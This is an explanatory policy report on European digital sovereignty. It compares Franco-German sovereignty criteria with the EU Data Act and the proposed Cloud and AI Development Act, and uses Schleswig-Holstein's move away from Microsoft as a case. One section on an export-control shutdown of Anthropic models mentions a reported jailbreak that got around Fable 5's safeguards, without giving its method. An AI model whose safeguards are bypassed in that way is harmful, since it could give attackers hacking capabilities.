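With a modular design, the three parts are separate and exchange data through defined interfaces, so the city can replace the payment function without changing the archive. Without modules, even a small improvement requires replacing the whole system.

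Open data formats matter most for the archive. If the supplier has published its file format, a competitor's software can read the old plans directly. Otherwise somebody has to write a converter and check thousands of drawings for errors. A single city can hardly make a large supplier change its format, which is presumably why the ministers also want European requirements on modularity, interfaces and formats.

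An SBOM (software bill of materials) lists the components in a piece of software. It is mainly used for security. When someone discovers a flaw in a common component, the city can check whether its permit software contains that component. If the city changes supplier, the list shows which components a competitor could obtain and which belong only to the old supplier. The ministers also want the SBOM to document code and interfaces, which goes beyond an ordinary SBOM. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up an SBOM from December 2027, but not to give it to customers, so the city should ask for it in the contract.

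The ministers divide exit plans into technical, economic and legal parts. For the city, these would cover how to export its records, who pays for the work, and how long the old supplier must keep the system running during the switch. The best time to negotiate these terms is before signing, while the supplier still has competitors. The city should also test the plan, for example by loading a sample of its records into another product once a year.

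A city can leave a supplier fastest if it already uses a second one, because it has a contract and trained staff for the other. Using two suppliers costs more every year, and it only helps if they don't share a weakness. Two American cloud providers protect a city against an outage at one of them, but not against a US government order that covers both.

Fermigier of the open-source association CNLL welcomes this dimension because sovereignty assessments that focus on foreign law often omit such requirements. Gaia-X also praises the emphasis on migration paths and multi-vendor strategies.

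### What the Data Act already requires

Under the EU Data Act, cloud customers have had a right to switch since 12 September 2025. The provider may require at most two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, during which it must assist the customer and keep the service running. If that is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months but must justify the delay. Afterwards the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve data. Providers may currently charge no more than their own costs for switching, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing, even for transferring the data out. They may still charge transfer fees at cost to customers who use two clouds side by side.

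The provider's duties under the Data Act depend on the type of service. For basic computing power and storage, it must take reasonable steps to help the customer achieve comparable results elsewhere. For databases, office suites and other ready-made services, it must offer open interfaces and export the data in a common machine-readable format. But nobody has to make the customer's own programs work with the new provider's database, and rewriting those programs is often the largest cost. The Act also does not cover software that customers install on their own computers, such as a desktop version of Microsoft Office.

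The joint paper therefore adds most on matters the Data Act does not cover. The Act's right to switch providers within months is of little use to an authority whose programs run only on one provider's systems, and modular design has to begin years before anyone wants to switch.

### Schleswig-Holstein's move away from Microsoft

The northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein is a good test of what "reasonable" can mean, because it is replacing nearly all of its employees' desktop software. A governing coalition set the goal of "completely replacing" Microsoft and similar suppliers in 2017, and its successor softened the goal in 2022, according to heise online's *Schleswig-Holstein drives forward the widespread use of open source*. The state parliament had decided on open source and a multi-vendor strategy in 2020, according to slides published by the chamber of commerce association DIHK.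 The project covers 60,000 computers, according to Niemeyer (2026), *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig*.

The table draws on a timetable that the state's digital minister, Dirk Schrödter (2024), presented at a conference, and on later reports. Neowin reported the original Linux target, which covered about 25,000 computers.

| System | Replacement | Timetable and progress |
|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar (Microsoft Exchange, Outlook) | Open-Xchange, Thunderbird | Planned for September 2024 to September 2025; over 29,000 accounts moved from April to mid-September 2025 |
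| Office software (Microsoft Office) | LibreOffice | Almost 80% of workplaces by late 2025, without the tax administration |
| Operating system (Windows) | Linux | Target: end of 2026; over 200 employees of the State Chancellery moved by September 2026 |
| Telephony (Deutsche Telekom) | OSKAR, an open-source platform | October 2024 to 2029 at the latest, as old contracts expire |
| Directory of users and access rights (Microsoft Active Directory) | Open-source directory | No date in 2024 |

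Schrödter's ministry expected to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend a one-off €9 million on converting workplaces and developing the software further, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. At that rate, the savings would cover the investment in about seven months. However, the €9 million covers only 2026, and the migration had started well before that. If the earlier years together cost three times as much, the total would be €36 million, and the savings would still repay it in under two and a half years, as long as support for the new software did not cost much extra. The estimate leaves out the working time that employees lost. The savings are also somewhat uncertain, because Schrödter (2026) dates them to 2025 in his slides.

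The email migration had problems in late summer 2025. Schrödter explained the causes to three parliamentary committees in a letter, Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein's *Migration der Landesverwaltung auf Open-Xchange* (2025). The state had decided to transfer everything so that employees would not have to sort old appointments. By mid-September this came to more than nine million calendar entries, many with documents attached, and the state expected almost 14 million in the end. The databases were too slow for this volume, and the delays were at times unacceptable, especially when people scheduled meetings. Technicians rearranged the databases over several evenings, and the state had to postpone the move of some offices, including parts of the police.

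Email kept working throughout because the system is modular, and the component that handles email runs independently of the calendar. The state could also call on several organisations. Open-Xchange, based in Cologne, makes the software; Dataport, a public IT agency shared by several German states, operates it; and Audriga, based in Karlsruhe, helped transfer the data. Open-Xchange promised to improve the slow database queries in a later version for all its customers.

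Other problems have taken longer to solve. The remaining 20% of workplaces outside the tax administration still needed Word or Excel in late 2025 because specialised applications depended on them. Kianusch Stender, a Social Democrat in the state parliament, told a local newspaper that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with the new programs. In the parliamentary question *Ersatz von Microsoft OneNote durch die Nextcloud-Anwendung „Kollektive“* (2025), the liberal politician Bernd Buchholz complained that the replacement for Microsoft's note-taking program lacked functions, often with no date for a solution. In October 2026, ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reported a study in which 49% of state employees viewed the change positively, a respectable but hardly enthusiastic result for a compulsory change.

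The operating system is the slowest part to replace. According to heise online (2026), just over 200 people at the State Chancellery had moved to Linux three months before the original deadline for all the computers. A "reasonable" period thus seems to be about a year for email, several years for office software, and close to a decade for everything together. That is fast enough to deal with rising prices, since each licence the state cancels saves money and reduces its dependence on the supplier. It would be far too slow if Microsoft stopped its services next week. An authority would then need a second system that was already running, at least for its most important tasks. The ministers do not distinguish between rising prices and a sudden loss of service.

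### Open source as a recommendation

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code. If the maker raises its prices or goes bankrupt, another company can take over maintenance, whereas only the owner can maintain a closed program. The two governments write that open source "can and should" play an important role in substitutability, but they do not require it. The accompanying BMDS press release sounds firmer, citing the "konsequenten Einsatz" (consistent use) of open-source solutions as an example of what the definition means in practice.

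Fermigier acknowledges that open source and open standards appear under three dimensions, which he calls unprecedented for a Franco-German text of this kind. He still wants an "Open Source first" requirement that suppliers can enforce. With such a rule, a ministry that preferred a closed product would at least have to explain why no open one would meet its needs.

The separate contracts for developers and installers that he wants, and that the joint paper lacks, would also make suppliers easier to replace. An authority with a single large contract loses its support when it dismisses the installer. With two, it can change the installer and keep access to the people who wrote the code. That access was valuable in Schleswig-Holstein, where fixing the slow databases required changes by both the operator and the maker. But two contractors can blame each other for a fault, and a small town may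 prefer one company responsible for everything.

There are good reasons to leave buyers some freedom. A strict open-source rule would have forced Schleswig-Holstein's remaining Word and Excel users to switch before their specialised applications were ready. It would also put a European company with closed products, such as SAP, at a disadvantage against Red Hat, an American open-source company owned by IBM. Free access to the code does little for an authority that has no one to maintain it and cannot find a company that will.

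The rule on open formats and tested data exports should be firmer than the rule on open source. They cost suppliers little, and without them it is expensive for a customer to leave even an open-source product. For the software, making open source the default and requiring written reasons for exceptions would give Fermigier most of what he wants without forcing anyone to use an unfinished program. "Can and should" is too vague to produce either rule, and the EU's wording of the CADA article on open source will matter more.

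### What Europe can supply itself

On infrastructure resilience, the ministers want Europe to control its critical IT infrastructure and eventually rely mainly on EU suppliers for it, but they set no date. Europe is much closer to these goals in some areas than in others.

| Resource | What Europe can supply | Where it depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Sites, buildings, operators | Processors and memory; American companies run much of the cloud capacity |
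| Electricity | Most of its own generation, including nuclear and wind power | Imported gas; solar panels, mostly from China |
| Chips | Chip-making machines; chips for cars and power electronics | Advanced AI chips, mostly of American design and Taiwanese manufacture |
| Networks | Equipment from Nokia and Ericsson; undersea cables | Some electronic components; transatlantic cables that American technology companies own |
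| Space services | Navigation (Galileo) and earth observation (Copernicus) | Satellite internet on the scale of Starlink |

For data centres, the main shortages are of suitable sites and cheap power. Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin have around half of Europe's capacity, according to the law firm William Fry on Mondaq, and London is outside the EU. Ireland's electricity grid is already struggling with the demand. The ministers ask for "competitive energy prices", but Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that EU companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. CADA includes targets for more data centres, but the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, warns in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that new centres in France will do little for sovereignty if they mainly serve American technology companies.

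In space, the ministers ask only for secure "access", a lower standard than the domestic control they want on the ground. Europe already exceeds that standard in navigation and earth observation. The EU is planning its own satellite internet network, IRIS², but it will not be complete before the early 2030s.

Europe's weakest point is advanced AI chips. Nvidia and a few other American companies design them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Even Jupiter, the supercomputer in Jülich that the EU co-finances as a European AI facility, runs on Nvidia chips. No European company could replace these suppliers within a few years, however much it spent. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to manufacture these chips, which gives Europe some bargaining power. Switching between American designs is also difficult, because many AI programs rely on Nvidia's own software.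 The criterion of "interchangeable hard- and software stacks" addresses this, since a data centre whose programs run on several makes of chip could buy whichever of them are available.

The EU has tried to obtain a political guarantee of access to American chips and AI models. In late June 2026, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that this guarantee was the main request of Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, when he signed in Washington, but that he returned without even an informal promise.

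A chip embargo would take effect slowly. Processors that a European data centre already owns would continue to run, although the operator could not expand or replace broken ones, and might lose software updates. Stocks of spare parts and longer hardware lifetimes, which the ministers mention under energy and sustainability, would give operators more time. By contrast, customers who use an AI model over the internet could lose access immediately.

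### When Anthropic's models went offline

Anthropic released its AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos was stronger in cybersecurity and available only to selected users. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive forbade access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not determine users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

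The government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that might give attackers access to its hacking capabilities. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and said that other public models could do the same. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

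About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, with usage limits initially at half the normal level, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports.

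Europeans disagreed about how alarming this was. A Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council believes the "kill switch" has become reality, though it thinks a large or lasting shutdown of ordinary cloud and office services is unlikely. It recalls that Adobe cut off customers in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. Reiners considers the fears overblown, arguing that Washington was reacting hastily to a security problem and has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies. He is probably right about the motive, since American customers lost access too. But the motive made no difference to European customers with deadlines, and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos were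 all American.

Several of the joint paper's best-known criteria would not have helped, say, an insurer in Lyon that used Fable 5 to summarise claims. Storing its data in Europe would not have preserved its access, because Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions", as LBC reported. Encryption cannot keep a service running, and a software bill of materials (SBOM) would not have helped the insurer foresee the order. The Data Act helps customers who want to leave a supplier, but not those whose supplier is forbidden to serve them.

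The criterion on headquarters would have prevented the surprise only by keeping the insurer from using Fable at all. The insurer would have had to work with a weaker model all year to avoid losing a better one for less than three weeks, which is not worthwhile for summarizing insurance claims.

Substitutability would have helped most. If the insurer's programs send their requests through a separate module that works with several models, the insurer can switch models within minutes. An exit plan would name the substitute and include a set of old claims for testing it, because a different model may need different instructions and make different mistakes. Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have been an adequate substitute during those weeks. Neither would protect against an order that covered all advanced American models, so the plan also needs a model from outside the United States, such as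 one from the French company Mistral.

The safest substitute is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the learned numbers that make it up. Once the insurer has downloaded it, no government can switch it off remotely. To run it, the insurer needs resilient infrastructure, meaning computing power that it controls, and will probably use American chips that it bought earlier. The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the leading American ones. Reiners expects them to tempt European users because they are cheap to run, even as the EU has become more wary of Chinese technology. A downloaded model can still contain weaknesses or biases that are hard to find.

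A security team that relied on Mythos to find flaws in a hospital's software was in a harder position, because if no other model is as good, changing provider means accepting worse results, however modular the system is. The team could have kept working with weaker tools, while more than 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos first. The French council concludes that Europe has to develop its own advanced models. Until it does, an exit plan for this kind of work can only list the tasks the team will have to do more slowly or postpone.

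## How the criteria compare with the proposed EU cloud law

The cloud law that the two governments hope to influence, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), is part of the Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package of 3 June 2026. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* also lists a revised Chips Act, an open source strategy, and a roadmap for digitalisation and AI in the energy sector. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks CADA may be the most politically loaded of the four. CADA would support research on cloud and AI and speed up the building of data centres. Its part on sovereignty, Title IV, would sort cloud services into four grades, called Union assurance levels, and require public bodies to buy according to them.

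### What each level demands

A service has to meet every criterion for its level and all lower levels. The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The table gives the main ones.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider itself | An independent auditor | An independent auditor | An independent auditor |
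| Control from a third country | Allowed | Allowed, if it cannot lead to access or disruption | Excluded, except for approved countries | Excluded |
| Staff | Support from outside the EU allowed under safeguards | Located in the EU | EU citizens located in the EU | EU citizens located in the EU |
| Customer data | In the EU, unless the buyer asks otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | As level 1, but the buyer cannot waive the rule for sensitive data |
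| Training of foreign AI on usage data | No rule | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Software from third countries | No rule | No remote interference; code audits; a migration plan | As level 2 | No foreign control over its development |
| Cybersecurity | State of the art | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |

Level 1 is mainly about location. The provider needs a company in the EU, but its owner can be anywhere. The American hyperscalers already have European subsidiaries and data centres, so they could probably qualify with their ordinary services once they keep all usage data in the EU. The only rule on foreign law at this level concerns countries that make companies report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a law since 2021, so the rule shuts out Chinese-owned providers. No similar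 rule covers American court orders. Obeying one would send data out of the EU and break the rule on location, but a provider does not have to show in advance that it could refuse.

At level 2 an American owner is still acceptable, but the provider must prove that neither the owner nor its government can reach customers' data, interrupt the service or impose foreign sanctions through it. How hard that is depends on the auditor, because the Commission's list of evidence is only indicative. The list includes proof that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request, even for encrypted data. Microsoft France could not give the French Senate that kind of guarantee. Customer-held keys would not meet this standard, because the provider could still hand over the encrypted files. A more lenient auditor might accept a separate European company with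 local staff and a written policy of refusing such requests.

The certificate is another uncertainty. The EU's cybersecurity agency has worked on a certification scheme for cloud services since 2019, but the EU has still not adopted it, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). IAPP's *Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act* attributes the delay largely to disagreement among member states over sovereignty criteria. Until the scheme exists, national schemes apply. If France used SecNumCloud, that scheme's ownership caps would keep American subsidiaries out of level 2 there. In a country with no scheme, the same subsidiaries would only have to meet the highest cybersecurity standards in EU law. The requirements for level 2 could then differ between countries, although CADA is supposed to remove such differences.

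Level 3 excludes providers controlled by a third country or by a company based in one. Control means decisive influence, a test that the Commission borrowed from the EU's defence fund. CADA has no ownership cap like France's, and it looks beyond the location of the headquarters, which the Franco-German criterion largely relies on. Auditors must identify every owner with 5% or more and examine shareholder agreements, vetoes and rights to appoint directors. They also check for loans and long supply contracts that give an outsider as much influence as shares would. A provider in which three American funds each own 20% would therefore pass or fail depending on whether the funds can make decisions together.

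Bleu and S3NS, the French-owned clouds with American software, seem able to reach level 3. According to a note in the Commission's annexes, joint ventures with a third-country company can qualify, apparently at this level. They would not reach level 4, because Microsoft and Google decide how the software develops. Eligibility for level 4 would be open to question even for providers that use only open-source software. For example, an American foundation employs the lead developer of Linux, though a European provider could argue that the licence lets it continue developing the code alone.

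### Approved countries

CADA contains a version of the "trusted international partner" that the German and French ministers left undefined. Under Article 18, the Commission could approve third countries whose providers may apply for level 3. The Commission proposes six conditions, all of which a country must meet:

- The EU recognises its data protection as adequate.
- It cannot use its control over a provider to obtain data in ways that conflict with the EU Data Act.
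- It cannot force a provider to cut off or degrade a service, or to apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.
- It does not obstruct the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
- Its market is open to European cloud services.
- It gives European providers equivalent access to its public contracts.

The ministers' list (human rights, democracy, the rule of law, data protection) describes what kind of state a partner should be. Most of the Commission's conditions concern what the state can do to a provider, which is more useful to a hospital worried about its records. On a plain reading, the United States fails at least two of them. The CLOUD Act gives it access to data, and nine days after the Commission published the proposal, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners. If applied strictly, the third condition could also be a problem for friendlier countries,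 since many have their own sanctions laws. The Commission discussed its plans beforehand with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which are probably the most likely candidates.

### How a service obtains its level

For level 1, a provider assesses itself and publishes a statement that it meets the criteria. The authority in its home country then checks the evidence. Small and medium-sized companies are exempt from this check, and their statements are automatically valid throughout the EU.

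For the higher levels, the provider hires and pays an independent auditor. The fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the provider related services in the previous year or audited it under CADA in the previous ten years. Taken literally, the ten-year rule means a company with five cloud services could need five auditors, although the same auditor can carry out the annual reviews.

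Once a provider has a positive opinion, it applies to the authority in the country of its main establishment. The authority has 60 days to examine the application, and its counterparts in the other member states then have 60 days to object. If the authorities cannot agree, the Commission can make a binding decision. A recognised service is listed in a public register, and its recognition applies in all 27 member states. Providers have to report any change that might affect their level, such as a new owner, and customers can claim compensation for damage if a provider breaks the rules. Unlike SecNumCloud, CADA does not give customers the right to leave without penalty when a service loses its status.

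Member states would have a year after CADA enters into force to appoint these authorities, but the whole law would begin to apply when that year ends. Because each recognition could take up to four months, the register could be almost empty when public bodies first have to use it. The Commission's financial statement mentions longer transition periods for some rules, but the article on dates contains none.

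### A health-records system from assessment to purchase

Suppose a member state keeps the health records of eight million people in the ordinary cloud of an American company. Under CADA, it would go through the following steps:

1. **Identifying the activity.** Within a year of CADA's entry into force, and every two years after that, the government lists the public activities that use the cloud and contribute to "the preservation of public order". It looks at the sectors covered by the EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, such as health, energy and transport, and at areas such as justice, policing and defence. Hospitals can hardly treat patients safely without their records, so the government puts the system on the list.
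2. **Choosing the level.** The government considers how sensitive the data are and how much of it there is, how likely unlawful foreign access is, and what an interruption would do. The choice is between levels 2, 3 and 4. It chooses level 3.
3. **Reporting to Brussels.** The government sends its results to the Commission within three months and explains where it departed from the common method. The Commission can set a different level if it finds the choice inappropriate.
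4. **Moving.** The American provider cannot reach level 3, so the health agency has to leave it within a reasonable period of at most 12 months.
5. **Buying.** The agency searches the register for services at level 3, considers whether to use several suppliers, and invites bids. Among the services that qualify, price and quality decide.

Twelve months is very little time. The Commission needed six months to choose the winners of its own sovereign cloud tender, and Schleswig-Holstein took about a year to move its email. A health agency that began its tender on the first day might have six months left to transfer the records, test every hospital's connection and train the staff. The agency would do better to have a tested exit plan before the government finishes its assessment.

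An authority may buy an unrecognised service if no recognised one can do the job and there is no reasonable alternative, if a similar tender in the past year drew no suitable bids, or if the cost of following the rules would be disproportionate. The Commission does not define "disproportionate". A ministry that finds European services too expensive will probably try the cost exception first.

Step 5 also depends on an unclear rule in the Commission's proposal. Article 30 requires authorities on the government's list to buy services at "level 2, 3 or 4", but it does not explicitly require the level that the government chose for them. The preamble refers to the "appropriate" level, so the Commission presumably means the chosen level. The health agency could still argue from the wording of the article that a level 2 service is enough.

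An ordinary town hall would have much less to do. If its activities are not on the list, it needs a level 1 service and can find one in the register. The law firm Eubelius warns in *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* that buyers will still have to know which level each purchase requires and check carefully that bidders meet it. Towns could also join purchases that the Commission organises for public bodies across the EU.

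### Requirements, encouragement and gaps

CADA covers all six dimensions of the joint paper, but some much more strongly than others. The table compares the rules for public buyers and providers, and includes CADA's measures on research and data centres where they concern the same subject.

| Dimension in the joint paper | What CADA requires | What CADA only encourages | What CADA omits |
|---|---|---|---|
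| Capability to implement and enforce | A provider established in the EU; disclosure of owners from level 2; no foreign control at levels 3 and 4, with exceptions at 3 | Nothing further | Means to prosecute cybercriminals; a duty to disclose owners at level 1 |
| Capability to design, deploy and use technologies | National strategies for cloud and AI | Research projects; a common curriculum; advanced European AI | A say for users and workers' representatives |
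| Economic value creation | Points for European added value in some tenders | 25% of purchases from innovative small firms | A measure of value added or skilled jobs; a minimum European share |
| Protection of data | Storage in the EU; barriers to foreign access from level 2 | Nothing further | Mandatory privacy-enhancing technologies |
| Substitutability and interoperability | From level 2, an SBOM for the auditor; at levels 2 and 3, a plan for replacing foreign software | Open source; several suppliers | Modular design; an exit plan for the customer |
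| Infrastructure resilience | Infrastructure in the EU; faster permits for data centres | European chips | Hardware in the four levels; satellites |

Measured against the joint paper, CADA is most demanding on foreign power over a provider and weakest on skills and substitutability. Its migration plan protects a European cloud provider whose American software supplier fails or falls under an embargo. Unlike the exit plan that the two governments want, it does not help a city leave the cloud provider itself, so the city has to rely on the Data Act. The SBOM goes to the auditor, not to the city.

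CADA's wording on open source is about as weak as the joint paper's "can and should". The heading of Article 41 contains the words "open source first", but the article only requires the EU and its member states to encourage public bodies to use open standards and open-source components, taking account of functions, security and cost. The preamble mentions an obligation "to conduct an open-source assessment", probably left over from an earlier draft, but the articles contain no such obligation. A ministry could therefore renew a closed-source product without explaining why, and Fermigier would get neither the priority for open source nor the enforceable rule he wants.

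The levels don't cover hardware. If they did, no European cloud could reach level 4, the highest, because all of them need foreign processors. But this means a level 4 service could run entirely on chips whose export the US government can block. The levels don't cover AI models either. The Commission counts online access to an AI system as part of a cloud service, but not the system itself or its underlying model, so a hospital could run an American model in a level 4 cloud.

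CADA goes further than the joint paper in two respects. The joint paper excludes defence and national security, while CADA would have states assess both and reserve the highest level for the most critical activities, including defence. The joint paper also rules out conditions on private purchasing. CADA would let private companies in critical sectors, such as banks and power companies, assess their own clouds, but the Commission could later make these assessments compulsory and prescribe measures to reduce the risk.

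### Fixed levels against flexible weighing

Under the joint paper, the hypothetical Service A, which has a non-EU owner and thousands of engineers in Europe, scores higher than Service B if a buyer weights all six dimensions equally. Under CADA, Service A's research centre would not count towards its level. Because it is under foreign control, it could reach level 2 at most, and only if an auditor is satisfied that the owner cannot access the data. Service B, which has a European owner, could apply for level 3. A buyer choosing a service for the health records would therefore have to rule out Service A before comparing the two.

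CADA thus rules out compensation where critics of the joint paper fear it most. The Commission's 2025 Cloud Sovereignty Framework used a similar minimum, but let each buyer choose the level. Under CADA, the state chooses it for whole groups of authorities. This makes sovereignty washing harder, spares small buyers an assessment they could not carry out, and gives losing bidders a definite requirement to rely on in court.

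The proposed law is more rigid than the joint paper. Everyone with access to a level 3 service, including support staff, must be an EU citizen. A German provider with one Swiss engineer on its operations team would fall to level 2, the same level as an American subsidiary, however long that engineer had worked in Germany. Under the joint paper, a buyer could overlook this. The Commission could change the proposed law's criteria without new legislation, and has to review them at least every 18 months, but until they change, the provider could return to level 3 only by replacing the engineer.

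CADA is also less precise than the joint paper, because it classifies activities instead of individual products or components. If a hospital's records need level 3, the government has to define the activity carefully, or the program that prints the canteen menu will also need level 3. Even if that program is kept outside the critical activity, it still needs a level 1 service, so CADA sets a low minimum where the joint paper would require almost nothing.

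For critical services, CADA's method is still better, because it settles whether jobs and research can make up for exposure to a foreign government.

### Points for European value and contracts for small firms

CADA still requires some weighing of bids that meet the minimum level. When authorities buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they must give points for a bidder's contribution to a European cloud and AI industry. According to Eubelius, this applies whatever the value of the contract. Bidders can earn points for software and hardware designed or made in the EU, for using European research results, and for innovation that makes Europe's supply more secure. Unlike the two governments, the Commission does not ask where the staff work or how much value added stays in Europe.

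The preamble suggests that points for European value should make up no more than 15 out of 120, or 12.5%. Suppose an American bid for a hospital AI system earns 90 of the other 105 points and 3 for European value, a total of 93. A European bid with 82 and 13 would win with 95, but if it earned 79 instead of 82, it would lose with 92. The points can therefore make up for a European bid being slightly weaker or more expensive, but not for a larger gap.

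The rule also contradicts itself, because CADA lets the criteria earn points but requires that they not be "decisive" for the award. Any criterion that earns points will sometimes decide a close tender, and it would serve no purpose if it never did. In the first case the criteria were decisive, because the American bid led by eight points without them. If "decisive" means that European value must never change the winner, the American bidder could challenge the result. CADA should drop the word, since the limit of 15 points already restricts the criteria's influence.

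Member states would also have to aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized companies. They would report every year and explain in their national strategies how they plan to meet the target, but would face no penalty for missing it. In the Commission's proposal, the article applies the target to all purchases of cloud services and AI systems, whereas the preamble applies it only to procedures for buying innovation. If a country spent €400 million a year on cloud and AI, including €40 million through such procedures, its target would be €100 million under the article and €10 million under the preamble.

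The target also sets no condition on whose cloud a small firm uses. A start-up's program for hospital appointments would count towards the 25% even if it ran on Amazon's servers.

### Tripling data-centre capacity

The Commission wants the EU to at least triple its data-centre capacity, but it gives the deadline as "five-to-seven years" in one place and 2030 in another. Tripling capacity by 2030 would require growth of about 32% a year from 2026, compared with 17% a year over seven years. The Commission also wants capacity to meet Europe's needs by 2035.

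Under the proposed law, member states would designate zones in which they prepare most of the permits for data centres in advance. Permitting a project in such a zone could take no more than 12 months. The Commission could also declare data centres that meet two of five criteria "strategic projects" and support them through EU programmes. The criteria include serving public functions like health care and having especially sustainable technology.

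None of the five criteria concerns who owns the data centre. An American hyperscaler could qualify by building an energy-saving data centre for hospitals near Warsaw. Having the servers in Europe would help with speed and with the rules on location, but the owner would still answer to foreign courts. One criterion rewards the use of European chips and servers, and the Commission plans to track how much of the capacity belongs to European companies. That share matters more than total capacity for the infrastructure dimension of the joint paper, which aims at European control.

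### Open Future's objection to the "public order" threshold

In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, examined Title IV for Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for open technology and public digital infrastructure. They conclude that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build up open and interoperable European technology. They argue that CADA describes dependence on foreign clouds as a sovereignty problem but addresses it with information security methods. Governments would assess how much harm a given service could do and, if they judged the potential harm to be small, keep buying from the same companies.

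Warso and Irion's most important argument concerns the first step of the risk assessment, in which a government asks whether an activity contributes to the preservation of public order. The government examines how sensitive the data are and what a foreign government could do with them only if the answer is yes. By their figure, about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1 without that examination.

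The text supports this view. A city's learning platform might hold the marks, absences and psychological reports of 100,000 children. Education is not among the sectors of the NIS2 directive, and the platform has little to do with policing or defence, so it would very likely stay at level 1, where an American owner is acceptable and no rule forbids using the data to train AI. The children's data are as sensitive as many health records, but nothing would prompt the government to consider that.

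It is less certain how many other activities are treated the same way, because the Commission does not define "public order". The preamble uses the term broadly to include economic security, and mentions monopoly prices among the risks of dependence. The NIS2 sectors are also broad, covering water, energy, transport and much of public administration. A government could list a large part of its work if it wanted to leave the hyperscalers, or very little if it wanted to save money. The Commission can correct a badly chosen level, but the article does not clearly allow it to add an activity that a government left out.

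Warso and Irion also fear that the framework will act as a ceiling. Under Article 30, authorities outside the list "shall use" services with level 1. If the city wanted level 2 for its learning platform, an unsuccessful bidder might argue that EU law prescribes only level 1. The Commission probably does not intend a ceiling, since it calls level 1 a "minimum requirement" in its explanation. Adding "at least" to the article would make this clear.

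The threshold is there because of trade law. In the preamble, the Commission relies on the public-order exception in the WTO procurement agreement. Warso and Irion recommend removing the threshold, or at least defining public order broadly. Removing it would be risky at levels 3 and 4, which exclude foreign-controlled providers. The risk is smaller at level 2, where American companies can still compete if they prove they can protect the data. Opening level 2 to any authority with sensitive data would therefore help the city's schools without making the exception much harder to justify.

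The Commission's impact assessment contains support for both a narrow threshold and a broader one. It reports that member states asked for common criteria with "highly critical use cases" in mind, so a narrow threshold is close to what they requested. But it also describes a much larger problem. Between 2017 and 2021, the American hyperscalers' share of the European cloud market rose from about half to two-thirds. Some European telecoms companies that had entered the business became little more than resellers of American clouds. A rule that exempts most public purchases will do little to reverse these trends.

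The same document argues that a narrow threshold can still have a strong effect. It attributes part of the American companies' early lead to orders from their own government, beginning with a $600 million contract that the CIA gave Amazon in 2013. A single security agency made a difference because it spent so much. European governments could have a similar effect if they pooled their orders for police, health and tax systems alone. Their contracts have so far been much smaller.

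Open Future's verdict looks right for most of the market. If Warso and Irion's 70% is comparable with the 90% of workloads that the Commission expects at levels 1 and 2, about 20% would fall under level 2 and 10% under levels 3 and 4. Hyperscalers could keep the 70% with few changes. Whether they keep the next 20% depends on how strictly auditors read the rules on foreign access. The Commission writes in the preamble that the "sovereign" versions now on sale do not solve the problem of foreign laws. European-controlled providers would have to replace hyperscalers only in the last 10%. That 10% includes the systems whose loss or misuse would do the most harm, so CADA could improve security considerably while changing little in the market.

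To close several other gaps, Warso and Irion would include critical hardware in the levels, make using several suppliers the default, and replace the encouragement of open source with a rule. They also point out that the ban on training foreign AI covers data generated by using a service, but does not clearly cover the documents customers store there. The Commission's list of audit evidence is broader and includes data "processed or generated", so the simplest remedy is to use those words in the criteria.

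They are also uneasy about how much the Commission would decide alone, including which third countries it approves for level 3. The Commission could add a country after the law is in force, perhaps under pressure in a trade dispute. They want a public consultation, a published assessment of each condition, and an independent board to coordinate national authorities. The German industry association Bitkom has a different concern. *Cloud & AI Development Act*, its paper, welcomes the proposal and asks for openness to trusted partners without diluting the framework. It also asks for objective, transparent and verifiable criteria, and a published assessment for each country would serve that purpose too.

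## How the EU could adopt the criteria

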